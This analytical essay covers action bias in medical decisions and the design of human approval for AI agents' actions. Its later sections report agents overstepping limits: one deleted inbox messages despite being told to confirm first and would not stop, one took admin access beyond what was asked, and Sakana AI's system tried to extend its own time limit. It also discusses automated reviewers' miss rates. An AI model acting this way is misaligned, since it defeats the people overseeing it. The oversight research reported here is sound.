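Researchers have tested some of the effects we might expect from rewriting a plan this way, but usually in other settings.

| Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|
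| People catch errors faster if the agent lists its assumptions | Tested with 12 people reviewing finished work, with uncertain results |
| They become too confident if a checklist looks complete | Tested in the same experiment |
| They approve less harm if the screen states the combined consequence | Tested with single requests, with uncertain results |
| They are less eager to act if they can still act later | Tested with students choosing between surgery and waiting, with weak results |
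| They make worse choices if "wait" is on the list | Tested with lung specialists, with worse choices in two of three cases |
| They choose a reversible trial over a permanent deletion | Inferred |
| Comparing options makes them question the agent's plan | Inferred |

The lung specialists are a reason not to assume that adding "wait" to every plan will improve decisions. An engineer who would have wrongly approved the deletion might now choose to wait, which is better than deleting but worse than checking or moving the snapshots. Including those two options lets the engineer make progress without the risk. Some participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wished they could suggest an alternative when the agent asked them to approve an action, instead of just accepting or rejecting it.

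The wording of the options also matters, and the agent would usually choose that wording. "Leave the company without a backup tonight" and "keep every snapshot until morning" describe the same option, but an engineer may be much less willing to choose the first.

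## What has reduced unnecessary action in medicine

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce unnecessary treatment, many of them in randomized trials with working doctors. Some researchers compared doctors with their colleagues or asked them to justify their prescriptions. Others changed the software's default orders, blocked risky orders, or trained doctors to avoid biased reasoning. Most of these trials measured unnecessary treatment or wrong diagnoses, which have many causes, so a method can reduce them without affecting action bias.

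A remedy can also reduce unnecessary treatment either by helping doctors recognize who needs treatment or by making them more reluctant to treat. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with a cough need antibiotics, and a doctor prescribes them to nine of those 10 and to 30 of the other 90. If the doctor gets better at recognizing who needs antibiotics, the unnecessary prescriptions could fall from 30 to 10 while the necessary ones stay at nine. If the doctor only becomes more reluctant to prescribe, the same fall would mean that about seven of the 10 patients get the antibiotics they need (assuming the same bell curves as before). In signal detection theory, better recognition raises sensitivity, while reluctance only moves the criterion. Researchers can't tell these two effects apart if their trial counts only unnecessary prescriptions.

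### Written reasons and comparisons with colleagues

Meeker and colleagues published one of the best-known trials in 2016. It covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and concerned adults with respiratory infections that don't call for antibiotics, such as acute bronchitis and flu. For 18 months, practices used one or more of three remedies, or none, as decided at random. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes them:

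- Under accountable justification, the software prompted doctors to write down why they were prescribing an antibiotic.
- Under peer comparison, doctors received a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the clinicians who had the lowest.
- Under suggested alternatives, the software listed treatments other than antibiotics.

Everyone also received education about the guidelines. Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group, but it fell significantly further with written reasons and with peer comparison. Suggested alternatives made no significant difference.

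*Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, a University of Southern California article by Hedt and Gersema, probably overstates the benefit of the two successful remedies. It reports that each reduced inappropriate prescribing by 16 to 18 percentage points compared with the control group, but also that the two together prevented one inappropriate prescription for every eight patients, which is 12.5 points. These figures can't both be right, and the larger ones probably describe the total fall in each group, including the part that also occurred in the control group.

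The researchers then removed the remedies and followed the clinicians through 7,489 visits over another 12 months. The table shows the rates of inappropriate prescribing that CIDRAP reports.

| Group | Start of the follow-up year | End of the follow-up year |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

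The gap with the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 for accountable justification and from 9.4 points to 5.5 for peer comparison. Only peer comparison was still significantly better than no remedy. Some practices had used several remedies at once, so the rows overlap, but the researchers adjusted for this when they tested the differences.

The researchers suggest that doctors may have noticed quickly when the prompts disappeared from their screens, whereas nothing visible changed when the emails stopped. Doctors who received the emails may also have come to see careful prescribing as part of who they are. Debra Goff, an infectious disease specialist who was not involved in the study, told CIDRAP that people comply when they know someone is watching. That could explain the fall in prescribing during the trial, but it explains less well why the benefit outlasted the emails. The clinicians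 were also volunteers, and in an earlier trial that gave doctors feedback on their prescribing, the improvement disappeared once the feedback ended. One of the researchers, Jeffrey Linder, suggested to Hedt and Gersema that clinics might keep the measures permanently.

These rates cover only patients who shouldn't have received antibiotics, so they don't show whether doctors also became less willing to treat patients who needed them. The emails gave some protection against this because they ranked doctors only on inappropriate prescriptions, so refusing antibiotics to someone with pneumonia wouldn't improve a doctor's rank.

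*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes an earlier pilot that covered about 3,000 visits in the year before the remedies began and about 3,000 in the year after. For infections that don't call for antibiotics, prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2%. For sinusitis and sore throats, which sometimes do, it fell only from 50.3% to 44.7%. If doctors had only become more reluctant to prescribe, by the same amount for every patient, we would expect the rate for sinusitis and sore throats to fall to about 18%. Judging by this rough comparison, doctors seem to have become better at matching the drugs to the diagnosis.

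However, some doctors may have recorded colds as sinusitis to justify the drugs they wanted to prescribe. None of the three remedies had a significant effect on either rate in the pilot. The doctors had all completed an educational module beforehand and knew that researchers were studying them, either of which could have caused the improvement.

### Changing the default

Doctors often take X-rays or CT scans before each session of radiotherapy to position the patient accurately. Under guidelines, daily imaging is unnecessary when the treatment is palliative. Sharma and colleagues (2019) made no daily imaging the software's default order for these patients at five practices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Doctors could still choose another schedule.

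The practices adopted the default at different times over two years, which helped the researchers separate its effect from general trends. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news site, the trial included 21 radiation oncologists, 1,019 patients and 1,188 courses of treatment. The share of courses with daily imaging fell from 68.2% to 32.4%.

That is a fall of almost 36 percentage points, but after adjusting for other possible causes the researchers attributed only 18.8 points to the default. Their separate estimates for the university practice and the four community practices were 22.3 and 27.5 points. The overall estimate is lower than both, so it can't be a simple average of them, and the exact size of the effect depends on the statistical model. The direction of the effect is much clearer, since all three estimates were statistically significant.

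Penn Medicine, the health system that ran the trial, reports that sessions without daily imaging were two minutes shorter on average. A session usually lasts only 10 to 15 minutes, so this matters to people in pain. The system later adopted the default throughout its practices, and one of the researchers, Mitesh Patel, said the effect had lasted. Penn Medicine gives no figures on positioning errors, where we would expect harm from too little imaging to appear.

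A default doesn't help doctors recognize which patients need daily scans. Results could improve anyway if doctors override the default for the right patients, but the imaging rates don't show whether the 32.4% who still had daily scans were the most likely to benefit.

Defaults can increase action as well as reduce it. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 562 patients with advanced cancer who were identified by an algorithm. For one group, the software ordered a consultation with palliative care specialists by default, and doctors who opted out had to give a reason. In that group, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care, and fewer received systemic therapy, such as chemotherapy, at the end of life (6% compared with 16%).

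An extra consultation seems to have reduced the use of chemotherapy, a more aggressive treatment. The trial combined a default with a requirement to give reasons, so we can't separate their effects. The fall in chemotherapy alone also doesn't show that patients lived better or longer.

Doctors don't accept every default. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease, found that doctors signed only about a third of the orders they placed using the option already ticked on the screen. An order didn't take effect until it was signed, so doctors had a chance to change their minds. In the radiotherapy trial, doctors could accept the default without changing their minds.

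*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviewed 18 hospital studies of 24 nudges, which are changes that make one choice easier or more noticeable without removing the others. Nine of the nudges changed defaults. Care improved with 19 of the 24, but only one study had a low risk of bias, and studies of successful nudges may be more likely to be published.

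### Blocking dangerous orders

Warfarin, a blood thinner, is more likely to cause bleeding when taken with the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists at two Philadelphia hospitals already phoned doctors who ordered both drugs, but some doctors kept prescribing them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial, begun in 2006, of a stronger measure.

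Half of 1,971 clinicians, chosen at random, now saw a warning that the software couldn't process the order. The other half continued to get phone calls from pharmacists. The warning described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To get past it, a doctor had to phone the pharmacy or record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Doctors used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

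The researchers counted a success when a doctor didn't reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times a doctor in the control group would have triggered one. The success rate was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed when the trial ended.

The ethics board had at first doubted whether the trial was ethical, because the control group would miss out on an alert that seemed certain to help. It later stopped the trial early because four patients in the alert group had gone without drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill and needed it to prevent infection, never received it. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or blood clot in the patients'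 records that the delays could have caused.

If doctors in the alert group had reordered as often as those in the control group, there would have been about 85 more reorders. Delays therefore harmed or endangered roughly one patient for every 21 reorders the alert prevented. If the drug combination rarely causes serious bleeding, the alert could have done more harm than good, but if it often does, the board may have stopped a useful alert. Strom and Schinnar say that settling the question would require reviewing the records of patients who later received both drugs. Some patients may also have received the second drug after the 10 minutes were up.

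The alert responded to the pair of drugs and used little information about the patient, so it shifted doctors' criterion towards refusing the combination whether or not a particular patient needed it. The exceptions were supposed to let necessary orders through, but they failed in four cases. This trial is unusually informative about over-blocking because the researchers looked for delayed treatment every month. If they had recorded only how many orders the alert prevented, it would have looked like a clear success.

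### Alerts that doctors override

Most alerts are easier to dismiss. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, quotes an older estimate that doctors override between 49% and 96% of them. Two likely causes are alert fatigue, the medical equivalent of approval fatigue, and the fact that many alerts are wrong or irrelevant. So you can't tell from an override rate, just as you can't from an approval rate, how many decisions were mistakes.

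The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert can help show whether the override was justified. In the study of blood pressure alerts, doctors overrode more than half. The alert recommended a drug, so overriding it meant waiting. The most common reasons they selected were that they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or discuss the matter with the patient. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* concludes that they had understood the recommendation and had good clinical reasons to delay a decision. Treating every override as a failure would have meant pressing these doctors to prescribe before they had checked.

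Doctors might pick whichever reason closes the window fastest. A promise to measure again is useful only if the measurement happens, and someone would have to check later records to find out whether it did.

The research on alerts is also weaker than its volume suggests. The 2025 review included 13 randomized trials, only two of which concealed which group the next participant would join. Of 56 studies that compared results before and after an alert, only 12 accounted for the time of year, even though infections and prescriptions vary with the seasons.

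Researchers also rarely measure what happens to patients. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* reviewed studies of prescribing software in primary and long-term care. Most outcomes concerned how doctors responded or how many prescribing errors they made. Only two studies measured hospital admissions, two measured deaths, and five used some kind of harm as their main outcome. A count of prescribing errors may miss cases where an alert makes doctors withhold a drug that a patient needs.

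### Training and checklists

Researchers have also tried changing how doctors think, rather than the software they use. A cognitive forcing tool makes people stop and question their reasoning before they settle on an answer. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a checklist called SLOW, which asked doctors whether they were sure, what information was lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be.

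Doctors and medical students worked through 10 written cases online, each designed to trigger a bias. Those given a checklist solved an average of 2.8 cases, and those without one solved 3.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the checklist to 0.45 more, so a large benefit is unlikely.

The trial had serious weaknesses, though. Of the 300 people who signed up, only 76 gave enough usable answers to be included, and the researchers had wanted about 168. People who finish 10 difficult cases online may already be unusually careful. The checklist also failed to slow people down much. Those who used it took about 25 minutes in total, compared with 23 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some people clicked through it.

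In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors talked through the same cases, most of them using the checklist. They liked it, and some who had settled on a wrong diagnosis made safer plans after considering the opposite. The trial shows that such impressions are poor evidence that a tool works. Also, a "safer" plan in medicine often means another test or an earlier review. A prompt to imagine the worst case could plausibly make an anxious doctor do more, so a checklist that reduces diagnostic errors might not reduce commission bias, or might even increase it.

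Other attempts have had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals trained to recognize biases made fewer errors in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. Training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases.

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, argue that such training fails because it teaches doctors about reasoning when they need to know more about diseases. Availability bias is the tendency to judge something likely because an example comes easily to mind. A doctor who has just seen a case of hepatitis may diagnose it again in the next patient with yellow skin.

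The experiment involved 91 trainee doctors at eight Brazilian hospitals. In a two-hour exercise, the trainees diagnosed written cases and listed the findings for and against each possible disease. They then compared their lists with experts' lists to see which telling details they had missed. Half the trainees practiced on diseases that cause jaundice and half on diseases that cause chronic diarrhea.

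A week later, the researchers showed each trainee a case of either hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, disguised as part of a different study. The trainees then diagnosed six new patients, three of whom resembled the recent case but had other diseases. On those three, trainees who had practiced on the relevant group of diseases were more accurate than those who had practiced on the other group (0.40 versus 0.24 out of 1) and gave the misleading diagnosis half as often. On the other three patients, the two groups' scores did not clearly differ.

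This is the best evidence here that a remedy can improve sensitivity, because the trainees became better at telling similar diseases apart when something biased them towards the wrong answer. But the exercise helped only with the diseases they had studied, and they were tested only a week later. Even the trainees it helped got most of the difficult cases wrong. The closest parallel among treatment decisions is probably the obstetricians who switched delivery methods after a complication, since they too seemed to give the last case too much weight. Nobody has shown that the exercise would change a decision to treat.

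Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, found 20 studies of how biases and personality traits affect doctors' decisions. Twelve concerned diagnosis, seven concerned treatment or management, and only two looked at what happened to patients.

*Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* proposes a checklist to counter commission bias, which recommends that surgical teams pause before scheduling an operation to "consider doing nothing". It offers no trial evidence for this. The lung specialists made worse choices when doing nothing was among their options, which is a reason to run a trial before adopting the checklist, and to count the patients in it who needed an operation and didn't get one.

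### Information for patients

The same review calls shared decision-making the antidote to commission bias, because many patients choose to avoid surgery once they have clear information. Yet many of the people who imagined having cancer chose surgery even though they knew it would lower their chance of survival, so information seems to help only some people.

In *Action bias in the public's clinically inappropriate expectations for antibiotics*, Thorpe, Sirota and colleagues (2020) asked 424 people in one experiment and 434 in another to imagine having a viral infection. Some learned only that the infection was viral, while others also learned that antibiotics don't work against viruses and can do harm.

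Thorpe and colleagues expected the fuller information to reduce people's desire for antibiotics without eliminating it, and they propose action bias as an explanation for those who still want the drugs. Giving full information is a good way to separate bias from ignorance, because a person who knows that a drug won't work can't be choosing it in the mistaken belief that it will. The separation isn't perfect, since some people may distrust the information, or may suspect that the doctor has misdiagnosed them and want an antibiotic in case the infection is bacterial.

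*Explaining and reducing the public's expectations of antibiotics* (Sirota, Thorpe and Juanchich, 2022) applied signal detection theory to the same problem. It found that explaining when antibiotics are needed reduced both expectations of antibiotics and requests for them among people in the UK, according to *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information* (Theodoropoulou, 2025). Such an explanation could raise sensitivity because it helps people tell which cases need antibiotics, whereas a general warning about overuse only gives them a reason to be wary.

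Warnings can also backfire. *Reducing demand for antibiotic prescriptions* reports a 2015 survey of 2,064 UK adults that included information about antibiotic resistance. Among people who had known little about resistance, 39% said the information would make them ask a doctor for antibiotics more often, and significantly fewer said less often. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, and some may have misread the question. Still, the people a campaign most needs to reach seem to have responded worst.

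### More options for doctors

Doctors' choices may also depend on how many alternatives they see. In a 1995 experiment, Redelmeier and Shafir asked doctors about a patient with hip pain whom they were going to refer to a surgeon. Doctors who could try either of two drugs were 19 percentage points more likely to choose the referral alone than doctors who could try only one. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that the difficulty of choosing between the drugs led doctors to keep the existing plan. This implied that software designers should keep lists of alternatives short.

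A later study couldn't replicate this result, and Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite. They gave 402 American doctors an updated version of the hip case and a new case, in which a patient with back pain asks for more of an opioid painkiller and an alert suggests anti-inflammatory drugs instead. Across both cases, doctors departed from the existing plan in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one alternative and in 62.1% when they saw two or more.

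A doctor is more likely to find a drug they like on a longer list, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that longer lists improve doctors' judgement. The table compares the results for the back pain case with what we would expect if every added drug were as attractive as the single one.

| Alternatives shown | Expected share choosing one | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 30.5% |
| 2 | 47% | 55.2% |
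| 3 | 57% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 64% | 55.2% |

We would expect most of the increase from the longer list alone. The last three groups had fewer than 70 doctors each, so the remaining differences could be due to chance.

Altinger and colleagues also designed the cases so that either the existing plan or an alternative would be reasonable. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the number of options, but because no answer was wrong, the experiment can't measure sensitivity or harm. It doesn't test doing less, either. In the hip case, the alternative was to make the same referral and also start a drug. In the back pain case, the researchers left out options such as exercise, so anything on the list would have satisfied a doctor who was too eager to prescribe.

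## What the evidence suggests for the design of approvals

Designers of AI agents could borrow most of the remedies that researchers have tried with doctors, such as changing a default or asking for a written reason. But a remedy that reduces unnecessary prescriptions may not reduce wrongful approvals. The table therefore separates the design choices tested with AI agents from those tested only in other settings.

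| Design choice | Support | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the supervisor is silent | Tested only elsewhere | Default orders in hospital software |
| Which actions trigger a request | Tested with AI agents | A simulated day with a personal assistant |
| Who reviews first | Tested with AI agents | Automated review of coding agents |
| What the request shows | Tested with AI agents | Four approval screens |
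| Whether waiting is offered | Tested only elsewhere | Choices by lung specialists and students |
| Whether reasons are required | Tested only elsewhere | Antibiotic prescriptions |

The tests with agents measured how often people allowed things they should have refused, whatever the cause, so none of them isolated action bias. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found a wide variety of designs with sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

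### When the supervisor doesn't respond

If the engineer is at lunch when an agent requests approval, the software can either hold the action until the engineer consents or let it go ahead unless the engineer vetoes it. Researchers don't seem to have compared these two arrangements for the same actions by an AI agent. The radiotherapy trial suggests that defaults can change what people do, but the doctors in it were placing their own orders rather than supervising a machine.

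As a starting point, an agent should go ahead without an answer only if the chance of harm is below the approval threshold, which was about 1% for deleting the snapshots. Moving them to another disk is easy to reverse, so a mistake might lose only 2 instead of 100, which raises the threshold to 33%. This favors requiring consent for actions that are hard to undo and allowing a veto for those that are easy to undo.

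For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and a chance to undo the action afterwards. This idea is untested. People who like to do something themselves might cancel too often, since cancelling is the only thing they can do during the countdown.

A veto also works only if the agent stops. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system that Sakana AI built to automate scientific research. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. An instruction to the agent may not be enough, so software outside the agent has to enforce the rule.

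### Rules written in advance

Asking people to approve every action produces more requests than they will read. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. One alternative is to let people decide in advance which kinds of action an agent may take.

Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and booking a ride to the airport. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

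Yan compared three designs. One group approved or refused each of 18 actions. Another saw only the 10 that an AI model passed on after reviewing all 18. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first or could never act. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

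| | Approve each action | Automated review first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but didn't clearly save time in such a short session.

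The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Each of the 35 people faced seven overreach actions, or 245 in total. Of these, 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, 31 were blocked by "never" rules, and 199 went back to the user under "ask" rules. Users approved 133 of those 199.

The approval rate of 67% isn't directly comparable with the other groups' rates, because people who chose "never" didn't see those requests. But that can't explain the whole gap. If we count everything the "never" rules blocked as a refusal, 60% of the overreach still went ahead, compared with 40% when people approved each action. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because it was 25 points among the 94 people from the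 initial sample.

It is unclear why writing rules made people more willing to approve. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. People in all three groups said they felt in control, including those in the group that blocked the least. Having fewer requests to answer is a less likely explanation, because the group with automated review answered about as few requests and approved less overreach.

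Some of these approvals were not mistakes, because overreach here meant anything beyond the assigned tasks. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked whether the assistant could phone the airport to confirm a flight said yes, which seems reasonable. No real money or data was at stake. But 17 of the 23 asked also let the assistant read their private messages, and 17 of the 29 asked let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. People also approved 24 of the 56 requests for kinds of action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take on its own initiative.

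An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, though it can look like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". It was a poor choice for private information in this experiment. A "never" rule would have blocked every overreach action of that kind without blocking anything the user needed, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions across all categories.

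Yan suggests showing people examples of the requests that an "ask" rule will produce, and turning repeated approvals into narrower rules. For example, someone who keeps approving messages to a roommate could allow all messages to the roommate and still be asked about new recipients. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce wrongful approvals.

### Letting software review first

In its March 2026 account of Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic describes how an automated reviewer can take over most approvals:

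1. The software lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, along with those the user has exempted. It ignores very broad exemptions, such as a rule that allows any Python script.
2. It lets the agent edit files inside the current project, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits.
3. For everything else, an AI model gives a quick yes or no on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
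4. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to allow something dangerous. In one case Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent could have made this sound sensible, but the user had never named that job, and it might have belonged to someone else.

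The table shows how often the reviewer made mistakes with the quick filter alone and with both stages.

| Type of mistake | Quick filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked an ordinary action (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed a real overeager action (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed an invented data leak (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes most of the wrongful blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. It makes the reviewer better at recognizing danger as well as less suspicious. By the signal detection formulas, sensitivity rises from 2.88 to 3.61 and the criterion rises from −0.07 to 0.85 on the real overeager actions. With the reasoning stage, the reviewer missed 17% of these actions, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

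Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the reasoning stage would prevent about 810 wrongful blocks and let through one more dangerous action. It would be worth using unless a dangerous action does more than about 780 times as much damage as a wrongful block. A wrongful block usually only makes the agent try another route, so the quick filter alone might be better for a company's live database.

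Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a destination for code is public or private. According to Anthropic's August post, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with attacks invented by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. These attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%.

The post also describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer caught the mismatch. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer also blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. That experiment is the strongest evidence that any of these design choices reduces harmful approvals, though it comes from the company that makes the product.

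### What is left for people to decide

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside website, so a user who wants them has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

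The reviewer can also mistake a vague request for permission, so people need to say exactly what they have agreed to. In an example from Anthropic, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history, but the reviewer may take it that way. An engineer who writes "free up space, but don't delete any snapshots" gives the reviewer a clear limit.

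A reviewer that passes only suspicious actions to people would make each request more worth reading. If 0.1% of all actions were dangerous and the reviewer had the error rates above, about 17% of the actions it flagged would be dangerous. People might refuse more readily as a result.

Yan's experiment suggests that people may not reject more overreach when an AI model screens the requests first. The model referred all seven overreach actions to people and only three required ones, so most of the requests they saw were overreach. It had also told them that it would ask about actions it was unsure of. They still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who reviewed everything. Claude Code avoids this problem by having the agent look for another route before it involves the user, but users then hear about fewer of the agent's attempts.

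People may also find it hard to check the reviewer. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on research priorities agreed at a conference in Singapore, list human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which could make it hard for human operators to understand and verify the oversight system.

### What the request shows

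In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with four approval screens, better information helped people refuse harmful requests. It also helped them understand what they were approving. They answered 57% of questions about this correctly with a short description of the action and 82% with a screen organized around the action's consequence. But they found the work much harder with the second screen, rating their workload at 43 instead of 27 on a standard scale.

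The software behind the screen can also block actions without asking anyone. In a separate test with one agent, this reduced the share of violations that went ahead from 43.3% to 5.0%. The software puts actions with missing evidence in a separate category, neither safe nor harmful, and in this test it blocked them too. A request could show the same distinction. "These snapshots have no second copy" and "I couldn't check for a second copy" are both reasons for caution, but the engineer learns only from the second that a check might settle the matter.

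*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. When an agent asks to delete snapshots, a link that opens them may therefore be more useful to the approver than a long justification.

The wording of a warning could also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a feature of the case, they kept to their original, unbiased judgement.

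This suggests writing "this deletes the only copy" in an agent's approval request instead of "recommended: approve". But in that experiment, people with sound judgement were given unsound advice. If people approve most dangerous commands on their own, a design that doesn't interfere with their judgement may not be enough.

### Waiting and written reasons

An option to do nothing led lung specialists to make worse decisions, but it might help supervisors who lean towards acting. An approval request could instead offer a specific way to wait, such as "list the files first" or "ask me again at 9 a.m.", so that the supervisor knows what the delay is for. Neither approach has been tested with AI agents.

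A requirement to give reasons reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions while it was in force. Nobody has tested whether one would reduce wrongful approvals, but its effect would probably depend on which decision requires a reason. Having to explain a refusal would encourage tired supervisors to approve. Requiring a reason only for approving an irreversible action would instead encourage them to refuse it. They would also have to write fewer explanations, so they would be less likely to paste in the same phrase every time.

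### Making people think first

Some AI systems use cognitive forcing, as the checklist for doctors did. For example, the software may ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, or hide part of its explanation so they have to work out the rest.

In simple, one-off decisions, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog*. But in a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to be violent, three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. It was least successful with people who don't enjoy thinking hard, who may need it most.

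*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which withhold some information to make people think. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. People relied on wrong suggestions less with a partial explanation than with none, and least with a full one.

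*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how people approve an agent's plan. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error: one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Before giving feedback, people either answered questions about what the plan assumed, considered what would happen if a key step changed, did both or did neither.

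People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who considered changes to the plan, but neither group differed reliably from people who answered no questions. So the experiment supports asking about assumptions rather than changes, but it doesn't show that asking either question is better than asking none.

After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the questions about assumptions lowered the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 times those of people who answered none, although the simple averages pointed the other way. In the adjusted analysis, people also did better on tasks with errors, whereas the averages show that they did worse. One possible explanation is that the adjusted analysis coded accurate and inaccurate answers the wrong way round. If so, the questions more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback. Until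 someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

The plan with irrelevant steps bears most directly on action bias, because the right response was to do less. But the experiment wasn't designed to compare types of error, so we can't tell whether the questions helped people notice unnecessary steps.

In daily use, people may stop using even a method that works. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants in an early experiment disliked cognitive forcing. It also quotes a view that professionals may tolerate such demands in high-stakes work, but that people typically abandon demanding systems when making routine decisions. An engineer who has to answer three questions before every file edit will probably switch the approval requests off. Engineers are more likely to leave them on if the questions appear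 only before rare, irreversible actions.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the legislative records don't explain why. They believe the provision naming it is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act doesn't mention action bias, omission bias or people's distrust of algorithms.

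Article 14 mentions automation bias but doesn't warn against intervening too often. Supervisors who hear only about automation bias learn to worry about accepting too much, and under a veto arrangement they may start interrupting work that was going well. This is an inference, since nobody has measured how such warnings affect supervisors of agents.

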